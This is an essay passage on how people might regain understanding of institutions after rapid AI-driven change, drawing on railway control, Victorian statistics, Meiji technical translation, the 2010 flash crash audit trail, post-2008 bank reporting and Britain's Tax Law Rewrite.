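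The distinction between one person losing understanding and everyone losing it is sound. But Heidari and Mohseni offer little historical evidence that understanding "usually" moved elsewhere, and some skills have disappeared when the people who had them retired. A later section covers what it took to rebuild them.

### Consent and accountability

Even a perfectly accurate system would need people to accept its authority. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people judge power by whether those who hold it have a right to it, follow recognisable rules and give reasons that others can understand. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules. If nobody can explain why a system refused a claim, the refusal looks arbitrary even when it is correct.

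Accountability requires more than a published reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a standard three-part test, in which an independent forum must get information, be able to debate it, and pass judgment with consequences. An AI-run appeals office could supply the information and issue thousands of judgments. Debate is harder to automate because it needs someone who can follow the reasons well enough to dispute them.

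How much understanding this requires is less clear. Abiri does not ask for an explanation of every output, and defines legitimacy by what people believe, so a convincing performance might be enough. The paper cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that orderly legal procedure made even online censorship seem more legitimate, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A government could therefore win consent with rules and reasons that nobody had examined. The need for consent supports the case for understanding only where somebody can spot false reasons and wants to.

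### How much understanding would be enough

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that the right amount of understanding depends on who needs to understand what, and why, just as a minister, a caseworker and a claimant each need to know different things about a benefits system. Most recent papers on the subject also argue for something between full understanding and none.

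The least demanding of these proposals is that people should understand a system's goals, its limits and the ways it fails, but not its inner workings. Abiri would have agencies publish what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer to reconsider the decision. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a system should make clear when an answer is uncertain or outside its scope. Citations alone are not enough, because users also have to be able to tell whether the source supports the claim.

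Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try to make understanding testable in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Before approving an AI system, the person responsible would have to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what it will do, challenge the case for it and revise their view. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A test is better than asking people whether they understand, because a clear explanation can leave them overconfident. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios on paper, including one in which a robotics company wants an AI agent to write its code, but they have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

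This approach also has a gap, because a minister can learn a list of known failures only after someone else discovers them, and a burst of change will keep producing new ones.

Park wants to keep a group of people who understand a field in depth, much as an automated water plant keeps engineers who know the chemistry. "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity," Park writes, and a country cannot produce that capacity on demand because the training takes years. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Park is lobbying for mathematics funding, but the point about training time applies equally to tax law or hospital administration. Heidari and Mohseni suggest labeling each AI-found result as either verified or understood, then sending scarce experts first to the results whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and to those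 on which many others depend.

Relying on a small group also concentrates power. By Hardwig's argument, outsiders cannot judge what experts tell them, so there would have to be enough experts, working independently, to catch one another's errors and lies.

Some people want understanding whether or not it is useful. Heidari and Mohseni consider it an achievement worth having in itself, and Terence Tao regards a mathematical proof that nobody has explained as incomplete. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin for the related idea that handing someone a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces their judgment instead of supporting it. Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of understanding need not slow anything down. An AI system could repair a fault and deploy the fix while an engineer reconstructed the fault in a separate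 copy and tried other repairs for as long as she liked. Pursuing this understanding still takes time and money that could have gone into finding new treatments.

Each position implies a different finishing line.

| Position | People have caught up when | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | independent tests show which systems are reliable, and for what | auditors' error rates hold up on new kinds of claim |
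| Goals, limits and failures | those who answer for a system can predict what it will do and where it is likely to fail | the minister can say who would gain if loans stopped counting as income |
| A small body of experts | some people can explain, contest and repair every critical part, and are training successors | a team could rebuild the payment rules without the AI |
| Understanding for its own sake | people who want to understand something can learn it, and enough of them do to keep the subject alive | a curious claimant can learn how the formula works |

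Delegation alone looks inadequate for an institution that can take away someone's income or liberty, because no human would be competent to criticize the rule or the reasons for it. Having officials who know the goals and limits, and independent experts who know the rest, would meet most of the objections and is a far smaller task than closing the whole gap in understanding.

### Knowledge that people might never grasp

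These targets assume that people could understand what AI produces if they put in the work. Carter expects AI scientists to develop concepts that do not map onto human ones, and fears that useful discoveries will go unused because no one can interpret them. This worry conflates three possibilities: the material might be too long, too unfamiliar, or impossible for a human mind to grasp even in principle.

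Boge and Paul Grünke offer a way to begin separating them. They call a process opaque if people do not know everything relevant about it, essentially opaque if one person cannot know it all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can. A tax code with ten million readable clauses would be too long for any one person to know, but a large enough office could divide it up, and somebody might find a shorter version.

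In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case for the strongest possibility, that language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They distinguish these from ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of but can follow once someone states them. Part of their argument is mathematical. Any way of sorting a model's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description.

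A real computer has finitely many states, so the difficulty is the length of the description. There are 2<sup>N</sup> ways to sort N states into two groups, and most of these have no description much shorter than N bits. Twenty on-off switches have about a million states, so describing a typical sorting takes about as much text as a short book. With forty switches, the description would fill a large library.

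This proves less than it may appear to. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of those sortings are arbitrary and of no use to the model, and they leave open the empirical question of whether trained models actually use any distinctions that humans can't express. The limit also applies to anything that communicates in finite messages, including another AI, so it isn't specific to human minds.

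They propose looking for an internal pattern that recurs reliably and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, but that has only weak or unstable descriptions, however researchers try to describe it. Finding one would show that people lack the concept now, but not that they could never acquire it. Park recalls a small network trained to do modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. Researchers understood it once they recognised that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics that people already had. To someone without that mathematics, the same network might have seemed alien. Carter's own examples of conceptual upheaval, including germ theory and quantum mechanics, also entered textbooks, though often only after a generation or more.

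Teaching experiments could help tell the three cases apart. If the problem is length, specialists should be able to follow any piece they are given and predict what happens when it changes, and a team should be able to follow the whole. If the problem is unfamiliar material, even short pieces would baffle people at first, but learners would improve with practice, and those who had grasped the new concept would make correct predictions about cases they had never seen. If the problem is an absolute limit, nobody would improve on a short, stable pattern, whatever the teacher, the method or the time allowed. Even then, repeated failure couldn't prove that understanding is impossible, because the teaching might be at fault, whereas one successful learner would show that it is possible.

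People might also partly understand something they cannot put into words. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn what activates a pattern, which other patterns resemble it and what happens when they suppress it. Someone who knew this could make predictions and notice faults, which is a good part of understanding, without being able to say what the pattern means.

Law has less room than science for categories nobody can state. A taxpayer cannot obey a rule that depends on such a category, so these categories could enter government only through decisions about people, such as whom to investigate or whose claim to review. A legislature could forbid agencies to use them in those decisions and accept some loss of accuracy.

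## Economic and administrative history: recovery after industrialisation

Industrial societies have been through a slower version of this problem. Steam power and factories changed how goods, people and money moved before anyone had the records to follow the change or the training to make sense of it. The records and training came later, after about two years in one case and about sixty in another. None of these cases involved catching up with an intelligent machine, but they at least provide real dates.

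### Railways and the crisis of control

In *The Control Revolution* (1986), the sociologist James Beniger describes how steam caused what he called a crisis of control. Before steam, even the largest economies moved at the pace of people, animals, wind and water, and clerks with ledgers could more or less keep up. Steam sped up the flow of goods, but information about them travelled as slowly as before. LibraryThing's description of the book lists fatal train wrecks, lost shipments and freight cars that went missing for months among the results.

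The Western Railroad in Massachusetts opened as far as Springfield in October 1839 and was extended to Albany in December 1841, according to Catskill Archive's *History of the Railways*. In October 1841, two of its passenger trains collided head-on. The company ran trains in both directions on a single track without a telegraph, so nobody could know where all of them were. After the collision, it set out who was responsible for each part of the operation and who reported to whom. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a short summary of Beniger's account, also mentions synchronised watches, rules for collecting data and three regional offices.

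Other lines also had collisions in the 1840s and began to record maintenance and track conditions, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Control Through Communication*, JoAnne Yates's history of American management. Larger networks needed more than records. At the New York and Erie, the superintendent Daniel McCallum argued that every post should have clear duties and that reports should pass up and down a hierarchy. His 1855 diagram is probably the first formal organisation chart. Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014) describes it as a response to the telegraph, which had made the railway more confusing to run by supplying more data than the staff could use. An organisation chart tells a manager whom to ask, which is essential in a group where nobody understands the whole, even though it does not explain how the railway works.

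These reforms came within a few years because one company could order them, but agreement between companies took far longer. Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes voluntary associations of railway officials that published a flurry of informative reports and then faded away without changing anything. Each railway went on developing its own operating rules. Companies also fitted incompatible brakes, so workers had to sort the cars by brake type. Automatic air brakes did not come into wide use until the federal government set safety standards in 1893 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2014). The officials had described the problem decades earlier, but they had no one with the power to act on it.

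Beniger dated the recovery of the economy as a whole to between about 1880 and 1920. The essay *Chaos and control* presents Herman Hollerith's punch-card tabulator, which dates from this period, as an answer to the same crisis. Clerks had needed most of the 1880s to tabulate the 1880 census by hand, and as the population grew they risked starting one census before they had finished the last. Shalizi's 1995 review of *The Control Revolution* summarises the book's argument that governments could plan entire war economies centrally by the First World War. If the crisis began with the railways of the 1830s, the recovery took about eighty years.

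Historians dispute how orderly the process was. *Getting it right the first time*, a study of the anthracite coal industry, argues that the key managerial reforms happened earlier than usually thought, so the techniques already existed when large firms needed them. Richard White's history of the American railways, reviewed in Books & Ideas, gives much more weight to disorder and chance. Shalizi admires Beniger's book but notes that it hardly looks beyond the United States.

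### Inspectors, registrars and auditors

In Britain the state did much of the catching up. *The social and technological origins of the information society* applies Beniger's theory to England between 1830 and 1900. Weller adds in *The Victorian information age* that people began to think of information as a thing in its own right only in the mid-nineteenth century, and that nobody could have had an explicit policy for it before then.

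Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, decades before Parliament passed laws on child labour in mills in 1802 and 1819. Those laws left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little, and nobody in London knew how long children actually worked. The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors with the right to enter mills, question people and prosecute owners, and required them to report regularly to the government. Their published reports were frank enough that Karl Marx later took much of the evidence in *Capital* from them.

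The Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, but the inspectors soon found that few working families could prove a child's age. A surgeon had to certify that the child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. England and Wales began civil registration of births in July 1837, so the first children with birth certificates turned nine in 1846, and even then many parents did not register births.

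Before 1837 the main records were parish registers of baptisms and burials, which missed many religious dissenters and gave no reliable cause of death. The system introduced that year recorded causes and sent the figures to a central office, where the statistician William Farr classified them, so officials could compare towns. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The comparison exaggerated the difference, because a fast-growing town full of young families has a low average age at death even if it is healthy. But the figures were hard to ignore, and under the Public Health Act of 1848 the central government could impose a health board on a district where more than 23 people per thousand died each year.

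Even with good records, people were slow to understand how cholera spread. After the epidemic of 1848–49, Farr found that London districts had fewer cholera deaths the higher they stood above the Thames. The pattern was very regular, and Farr took it as support for the common belief that foul air spread the disease. The physician John Snow thought the cause was contaminated water. In 1854 he used the registrars' records of deaths to compare houses supplied by two water companies in the same streets of south London. One company drew its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, and its customers died of cholera at more than eight times the rate of the other's. Farr accepted that water was the main route only after the epidemic of 1866, 29 years after registration began.

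Farr's rule could have passed a check against the 1849 epidemic and would still have misled anyone who used it to decide what to do. Only Snow's explanation could predict that moving a water company's intake upstream would save lives. Showing which was right took a rival theory and a lucky comparison as well as the records.

Rules on company accounts took longer to develop, and for a time they were loosened. An Act of 1844 let people form companies by simple registration and required those companies to file audited balance sheets. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856, reasoning that accounts were a matter between a company and its shareholders. It did not make annual audits compulsory for companies in general until 1900, and it did not require public companies to file balance sheets again until 1907. Accountants knew how to draw up balance sheets throughout those years, but outsiders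 could not see them because the law no longer required companies to file them.

### National income accounts

When the American economy collapsed after 1929, the federal government had figures for freight-car loadings, share prices and the output of some industries, but no official, current estimate of the country's total income. Officials could tell that the economy was doing badly, but not how badly or who had lost most. In June 1932 the Senate asked the Department of Commerce for estimates. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the results, which reached the Senate in January 1934, showed that national income had roughly halved between 1929 and 1932.

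The Senate therefore got its answer more than four years after the slump began, but only about eighteen months after requesting it. Once someone with authority asked, a small team could answer quickly because economists had already spent more than a decade working out how to add up incomes without counting anything twice.

Kuznets's figures measured the collapse but did not explain it, and economists still argue about the causes. In 1942, Kuznets and colleagues at the War Production Board used the accounts to show that the armed forces planned to buy more than the economy could produce. The 1942 analysis meets the test of understanding better than the 1934 report did, because it predicted what would go wrong with a plan.

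### Engels' pause

Britain had no such accounts during its industrial revolution, and economists are still working out what happened to its workers. The best-known estimate is in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. On these figures, ordinary workers waited about sixty years to share fully in the gains.

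Allen explains the delay in wage growth through investment. New machinery raised the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of that profit. Once they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, wages began to rise with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Crafts recalculates that output per worker rose by 39 percent instead of 46, and notes that wages rose by 18 percent instead of 12 when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. With better data, published in 2015, the gap between output per worker and wages was small until 1820, widened for two decades and had nearly closed by 1850. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly between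 1800 and 1860, from 56 to 60 percent, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.

Much of that disagreement about shares comes from the choice of prices. Workers spent their wages on food and rent, while Britain's factories made cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Wages therefore grew faster relative to the prices of what the country produced than relative to the prices of what workers bought. Output prices are the right ones for measuring labour's share, and consumer prices for measuring living standards. Other economists estimate that real wages rose 35 or 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

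Engels' pause measures how long people may have to live with the costs of a transformation, but it cannot be used to estimate the catch-up rate, because wages do not measure understanding. A mill hand in 1860 could buy more than her grandmother without knowing any better how the mill set her pay, and Allen's mechanism of saving and investment does not involve learning. The dispute over how much wages rose is more relevant to understanding. Nobody kept the right records at the time, so 180 years later experts still disagree about whether the rise was an eighth or nearly a half.

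### Cultural lag

The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that technology tends to change first and that the laws, customs and organisations that depend on it adjust later, a delay he called cultural lag. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the 1870s, but legal rules from the age of small workshops still required an injured worker to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Most states brought in automatic compensation only after 1910.

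It is easy to draw up a list of lags in Ogburn's manner.

| Change | Means of following it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Western Railroad reaches Springfield, 1839 | Defined duties and reporting, 1841 | 2 years |
| Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | Factory inspectors, 1833 | 62 years |
| Cholera reaches Britain, 1831 | Farr accepts that water spreads it, 1866 | 35 years |
| Company formation by registration, 1844 | Compulsory annual audits, 1900 | 56 years |
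| American slump begins, 1929 | National income estimates, 1934 | More than 4 years |

The theory is much harder to test, because researchers have to choose when a lag starts and ends. The lag in factory inspection is 31 years instead of 62 if they measure from 1802, the year of the first law on child labour in mills. The lag in national accounts is 65 years instead of about four if they measure from 1869, when a railway first linked the American coasts. The end date depends on when they judge that an institution has adjusted, which depends on what they think it ought to do. With that much freedom, they can find a lag almost anywhere, and no result would count against the theory.

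Delays also often came from resistance, which the word "lag" obscures by suggesting that people were slow to learn. Mill owners fought inspection, and company directors had reasons for keeping their accounts private. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, a quarter of a century before the United States, and since the two countries had much the same machinery, the gap must have come largely from politics.

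### Translation in Meiji Japan

A better test would start with a prediction of where and when learning should have an effect. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) come close to this in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, using data from Japan, which had to absorb eighty years of Western technology at once. They argue that Japan became the first country outside the West to industrialise because its government put technical knowledge into books that Japanese people could read.

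The usual explanations for Japan's industrialisation do not fit the dates well. Japan opened to foreign trade in 1858. The Meiji Restoration of 1868 replaced the shogun's government with one committed to modernisation, which had carried out many of its most important reforms by 1875. Yet in 1883 about four fifths of Japan's exports were still raw or unprocessed goods. Over the next 13 years, the share of manufactures in exports tripled to around 60 percent.

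Technical books were scarce in most languages. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues in 33 languages for works on industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science, and found that as of 1870, 84 percent of them were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Eight Western technical books were translated into Japanese between 1500 and 1860.

One obstacle was vocabulary. In 1854 an American fleet brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to show to the Japanese, but their language still gained only about a hundred new words a year, and people who had seen the machines lacked the words to discuss them. Translators also needed to agree on terms, because readers would be confused if every book used a different word for a steam engine. A government institute solved both problems with English–Japanese dictionaries, building new terms from Chinese characters that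 educated readers already knew. "Telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". After a small dictionary in 1862, a wider printing in 1866 and a much larger dictionary in 1871, the number of new words rose to more than a thousand a year.

Before the dictionaries, it could take years to put a book to use. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, knew Dutch but no English, and waited a year for a Dutch translation of an English book on spinning. The mill opened eleven years after a local lord hired him as an adviser. By 1900, translators had put 608 Western technical books into Japanese. About three quarters of the translators who worked between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that rivals could paraphrase. Including original works, Japan's national library held 706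 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. The 1890 total was higher than that of any language except English and French in 1870.

To find out whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues worked out which industries had most to learn from Britain. They collected 460 English-language technical manuals and compared the vocabulary for each industry with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere, and scored the similarity as

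relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

where P is the list for the patents and M the list for the industry's manuals. The score would be 0 if the two had no words in common and 1 if they used the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. The measure uses nothing that anyone wrote in Japanese, so it does not depend on which industries Japan's translators favoured.

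They then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, using trade data for 37 countries and regions. In Japan, an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster, with a margin of error from about 6 to 19 points. Its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, which would add up to about a third over 25 years. The productivity figure is more informative, because exports that start near zero can easily grow very fast. The scores accounted for only about a ninth of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries.

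Outside Japan, in regions without many technical books in their own language, the industries with most to learn from Britain tended to grow more slowly than others. These industries did better in regions that spoke one of the four well-supplied languages, but adding the paper's coefficients together gives an effect only slightly above zero, far smaller than Japan's. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan had more to gain because it started late.

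The timing is the most persuasive part of the evidence. Between 1875 and 1880, Japan looked like the regions without books, and the industries with most to learn grew more slowly than the rest. By 1890 that gap had closed, and by 1895 the industries with most to learn were clearly growing faster. The early years fit the version of the learning model in which people who understand little at first learn slowly.

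Access to foreign experts and schooling changed too, not just the supply of books. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, whom one official called "live machines", to pass on the tacit knowledge that manuals left out. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890. Either change could have helped most in the industries that used British technology. Juhász and colleagues reply that the hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875 and that literacy rises too gradually to explain such a sudden change. Their reply is more convincing about the foreigners than about the schools, since children who started school in the 1870s began work in the 1880s and 1890s, just when the effect appears. The safest interpretation is that the books helped in combination with people who could read them and teachers who could show what they left out.

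The number of technical books in China rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and conclude that readable technical knowledge is necessary for development but not sufficient.

Even in Japan, about forty years passed between the arrival of the American ships in 1853 and the first clear effect on exports. The Japanese also had foreign experts to learn from, which people might not have after a burst of AI-driven change. AI could certainly have spared Ishikawa the year's wait for a Dutch translation, but naming the new things and teaching a population to use the words would probably still take longer than translating the books.

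### Differences from an AI-driven burst

The most obvious difference between industrialisation and a burst of AI-driven change is speed. By Crafts's figures, British output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the six decades before 1830. If it took decades to get inspectors into the mills when change was that slow, similar delays would far outlast a ten-year burst, and the first inspection reports might describe factories that no longer existed.

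AI could shorten only some of these delays. It would tabulate a census quickly, and with the registrars' records it might have tested Snow's theory against Farr's in an afternoon. It would have done less to shorten the 44 years in which British companies could avoid an audit, because that delay resulted from a decision by Parliament. Judging by these cases, people catch up fastest when the harm is visible and a single body has the power to act, as on the Western Railroad. A bank run or a failed payment system would probably get a quick response. A slow rise in wrongly refused benefit claims, spread over many agencies, would probably take longer to correct, as with the railway brakes.

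In nearly every case, recovery depended on new records and on new kinds of professional to keep and interpret them: inspectors, registrars, statisticians, auditors and engineers. This was expensive. In Japan, education alone took 11 percent of the government's budget in 1880, and the salaries of foreign experts took about 2 percent in 1876. A heavy land tax paid for much of this. The government also had to force schooling on parents. The education ministry admitted in an 1877 report that they did not see the use of it and were complaining.

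Making society easier to understand had other drawbacks, as with Scott's forests. Kuznets left unpaid housework out of national income because it was hard to value, and warned that the total was a poor guide to a nation's welfare. Governments still came to use the total to guide policy, and uncounted work was easy to overlook. Railway reports that helped managers track trains also gave them closer control over the workers. A society that rebuilt its institutions to be easier to understand after a burst of AI-driven change would face similar choices about what to leave out and whom to monitor.

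These histories are also a biased sample. Historians can date a recovery only where somebody noticed the gap in understanding and built the records that closed it. Cases where nobody did are missing from the sample, so the typical lag was probably longer than the known ones.

Industrial societies also had a reason to educate people that may not last. Railways needed conductors who could follow a timetable, and Japan's mills needed engineers who could read a manual, so employers and governments gained directly when people understood more. Inspectors could also ask workers what happened on the mill floor. If AI runs the mills and offices, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, governments will have to pay for human understanding without getting better-run mills in return, and inspectors will have no workers to ask.

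## The record of reform: redesigning institutions so that people can understand them

Nineteenth-century governments built up inspection and statistics piecemeal, usually after a scandal or an epidemic. More recent reformers have tried to make particular institutions understandable again, and their results are easier to judge because their work had deadlines and evaluations. Three well-documented attempts involved American stock markets, international banking and British tax law. Each took a decade or more, even though the reformers had computers and legal authority.

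### The flash crash and the audit trail

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained the swing. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

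Two federal agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. The full report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The report mainly blamed one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. A program made the sales at a pace tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

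In 2015 the CFTC and federal prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim using data on every E-mini order, timed to the millisecond. Large orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, had almost no effect on later prices, so they thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash and agreed with the 2010 report instead. They could not rule out that some trading program had been watching for such orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in November 2016, but his plea did not settle what his orders had caused.

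Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* emphasises a different weakness. The same share trades in many places, and traders normally keep its prices together by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the research, prices drifted apart just before the crash, and the shares whose prices did so first were the first to collapse. A seller in one market could then find buyers only in that market.

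More data might not settle the argument, because researchers cannot see the instructions inside the trading programs or rerun the afternoon with one order removed. Farr had the same problem with cholera, when good records fitted more than one theory.

Regulators did lack data, though. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule that ordered a single database of trading, describes how they had to "cobble together disparate data" from incomplete and sometimes outdated systems. Under the rule, every exchange and broker would report each order and everything that happened to it by 8 a.m. the next day. Each broker and customer would have one code across all markets, and firms would have to synchronise their clocks.

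The SEC proposed this database 20 days after the crash. The timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) shows that the agency adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for carrying it out in November 2016. The exchanges chose a company to build the database in January 2017 and replaced that company two years later. The SEC did not approve a revised way of paying for the database until September 2023. In *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, Schiffrin (2025) says that the trail became fully operational only "recently" and credits it with exposing a $47 million scheme to trade ahead of a large investor's orders. Schiffrin works for Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

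By then the trail had powerful opponents, including two SEC commissioners who compared it to something from "a dystopian surveillance state". In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names, addresses and birth years because thieves could use them to impersonate investors (Markets Media, *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT*, 2025). It later allowed the final linked history of each order to arrive five days after the trade. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved further cuts, which it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year from a budget of about $249 million.

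The trail covers shares and share options but not futures, a gap that money would not fix. The official account of the crash begins in the futures market, so investigators would still have to combine two agencies' records to reconstruct a similar crash.

### Banking after 2008

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had thousands of subsidiaries and more than 900,000 open derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Most were private agreements between two firms, so no regulator could work out who stood to lose. Databases also used different names and codes for the same company.

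In response, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed in 2009 that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to central databases. In 2012 they endorsed a common identifier, a 20-character code for each legal entity.

American dealers began reporting some of these contracts at the end of 2012, but regulators struggled to use the reports. In March 2013 the CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The nickname referred to a JPMorgan Chase trader whose positions had lost the bank more than $6 billion the year before and were already front-page news.

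The European Union has required both sides of a derivatives contract to report it since 2014, so that supervisors can compare the two reports. In 2021, the EU's markets regulator could not match the reports for nearly half of open contracts. The investment firm Archegos had used derivatives with several banks to make huge bets on a few shares, and none of the banks could see its contracts with the others. When Archegos collapsed that spring, its banks lost about $10 billion. The US Congress had ordered reporting of this type of contract in 2010, but reporting did not begin until November 2021.

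The identifier spread quickly only where rules required it. By 2019 about 1.4 million entities had one, but the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that few firms outside the derivatives and securities markets had adopted it.

Regulators also made large banks write "living wills", plans for closing them down without a public rescue. Some were tens of thousands of pages long. In April 2016, nearly four years after the first American plans, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks as not credible. The rejections helped more than the length of the plans did, because banks then had to simplify their structures and show which subsidiaries could keep running in a crisis.

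The biggest test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was close to failure. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis. The Financial Stability Board later judged that the plan could have been carried out. Officials knew far more about Credit Suisse than anyone had known about Lehman, but they did not trust that knowledge enough to use the plan.

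### The Tax Law Rewrite

Markets and banks needed new records, but British tax law was already written down. People complained that hardly anyone could read it. Kenneth Clarke, then chancellor, launched the Tax Law Rewrite Project in 1996 and called it "as ambitious as translating the whole of War and Peace into lucid Swahili", according to Taxation's *Tax Law Rewrite draws to a close* (2009). Drafters put the law on direct taxes into shorter sentences and a more logical order, and replaced old words such as "emoluments" with "earnings". They could make only minor changes to what the law did. By 2010 they had produced seven Acts.

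The tax authority, HMRC, then paid for an evaluation. Ipsos MORI (2011) held 35 interviews with accountants, lawyers, trainers, tax officials and others who used the three new income tax Acts. Official forecasts had put the savings at £40 million to £100 million from one Act and £18 million to £72 million from another. None of the interviewees had noticed any significant saving. The new text was easier to follow, but it was so much longer that reading it used up the time they gained. One large accountancy firm put the cost of retraining its staff at half a million pounds.

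Beginners gained most. One trainer said that a passage on tax avoidance had grown from two pages to 20, but that "you can actually see what it's trying to get at". A trainer at one law firm reportedly needed about half as long to show trainees how the first of the income tax Acts worked. In the learning model, that would double the catch-up rate for one small task, but the evidence is a single second-hand remark.

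Experienced lawyers often found the rewritten tax Acts worse because they knew the old law by heart and now had to work in both versions. One asked a junior colleague when a tax charge arose. The colleague misread the new Act, and the lawyer noticed only because he knew the old one. Lawyers also worried about ambiguity, such as whether "consideration" kept its technical meaning in a passage of plain English. Tax Journal's *Tax law rewrite project* describes *Scambler v HMRC*, in which a tribunal set out when a court may use the old law to interpret the new.

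The interviews took place within three years of the last income tax Act, so some of these costs were temporary. The benefits were temporary too. For example, Parliament changed the rules on paying employees in shares about a month after the first income tax Act had tidied them up. Cussons's *Tax Law Rewrite* put Britain's primary tax legislation at well over 9,000 pages, of which the three rewritten income tax Acts made up about 2,000. Parliament kept adding to the rest faster than drafters could rewrite it.

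Most interviewees thought the project had missed its chance, because the hard part of tax law was the concepts and the drafters had no authority to simplify them. They also agreed that ordinary taxpayers would never read the Acts, however clear. The rewrite made the Acts easier to read for people entering the profession but left almost as much to understand as before.

### AI as a reader of law

Before reformers can simplify a body of law, they have to find out what is in it. In the 1980s the US Justice Department spent two years trying to count federal crimes and gave up. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, an AI system built at Stanford University's RegLab that makes such searches practical. STARA divides a legal code into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references each depends on. A language model then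 selects the provisions that match the query.

RegLab and San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to look for every report the city's laws require. It found 528 in about 16 million words. The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by a tenth. One provision required a report on newspaper racks every two years. The city attorney's staff then asked each department what it still needed, and by June 2025 had proposed to delete or merge 36 percent of the reports the city could change.

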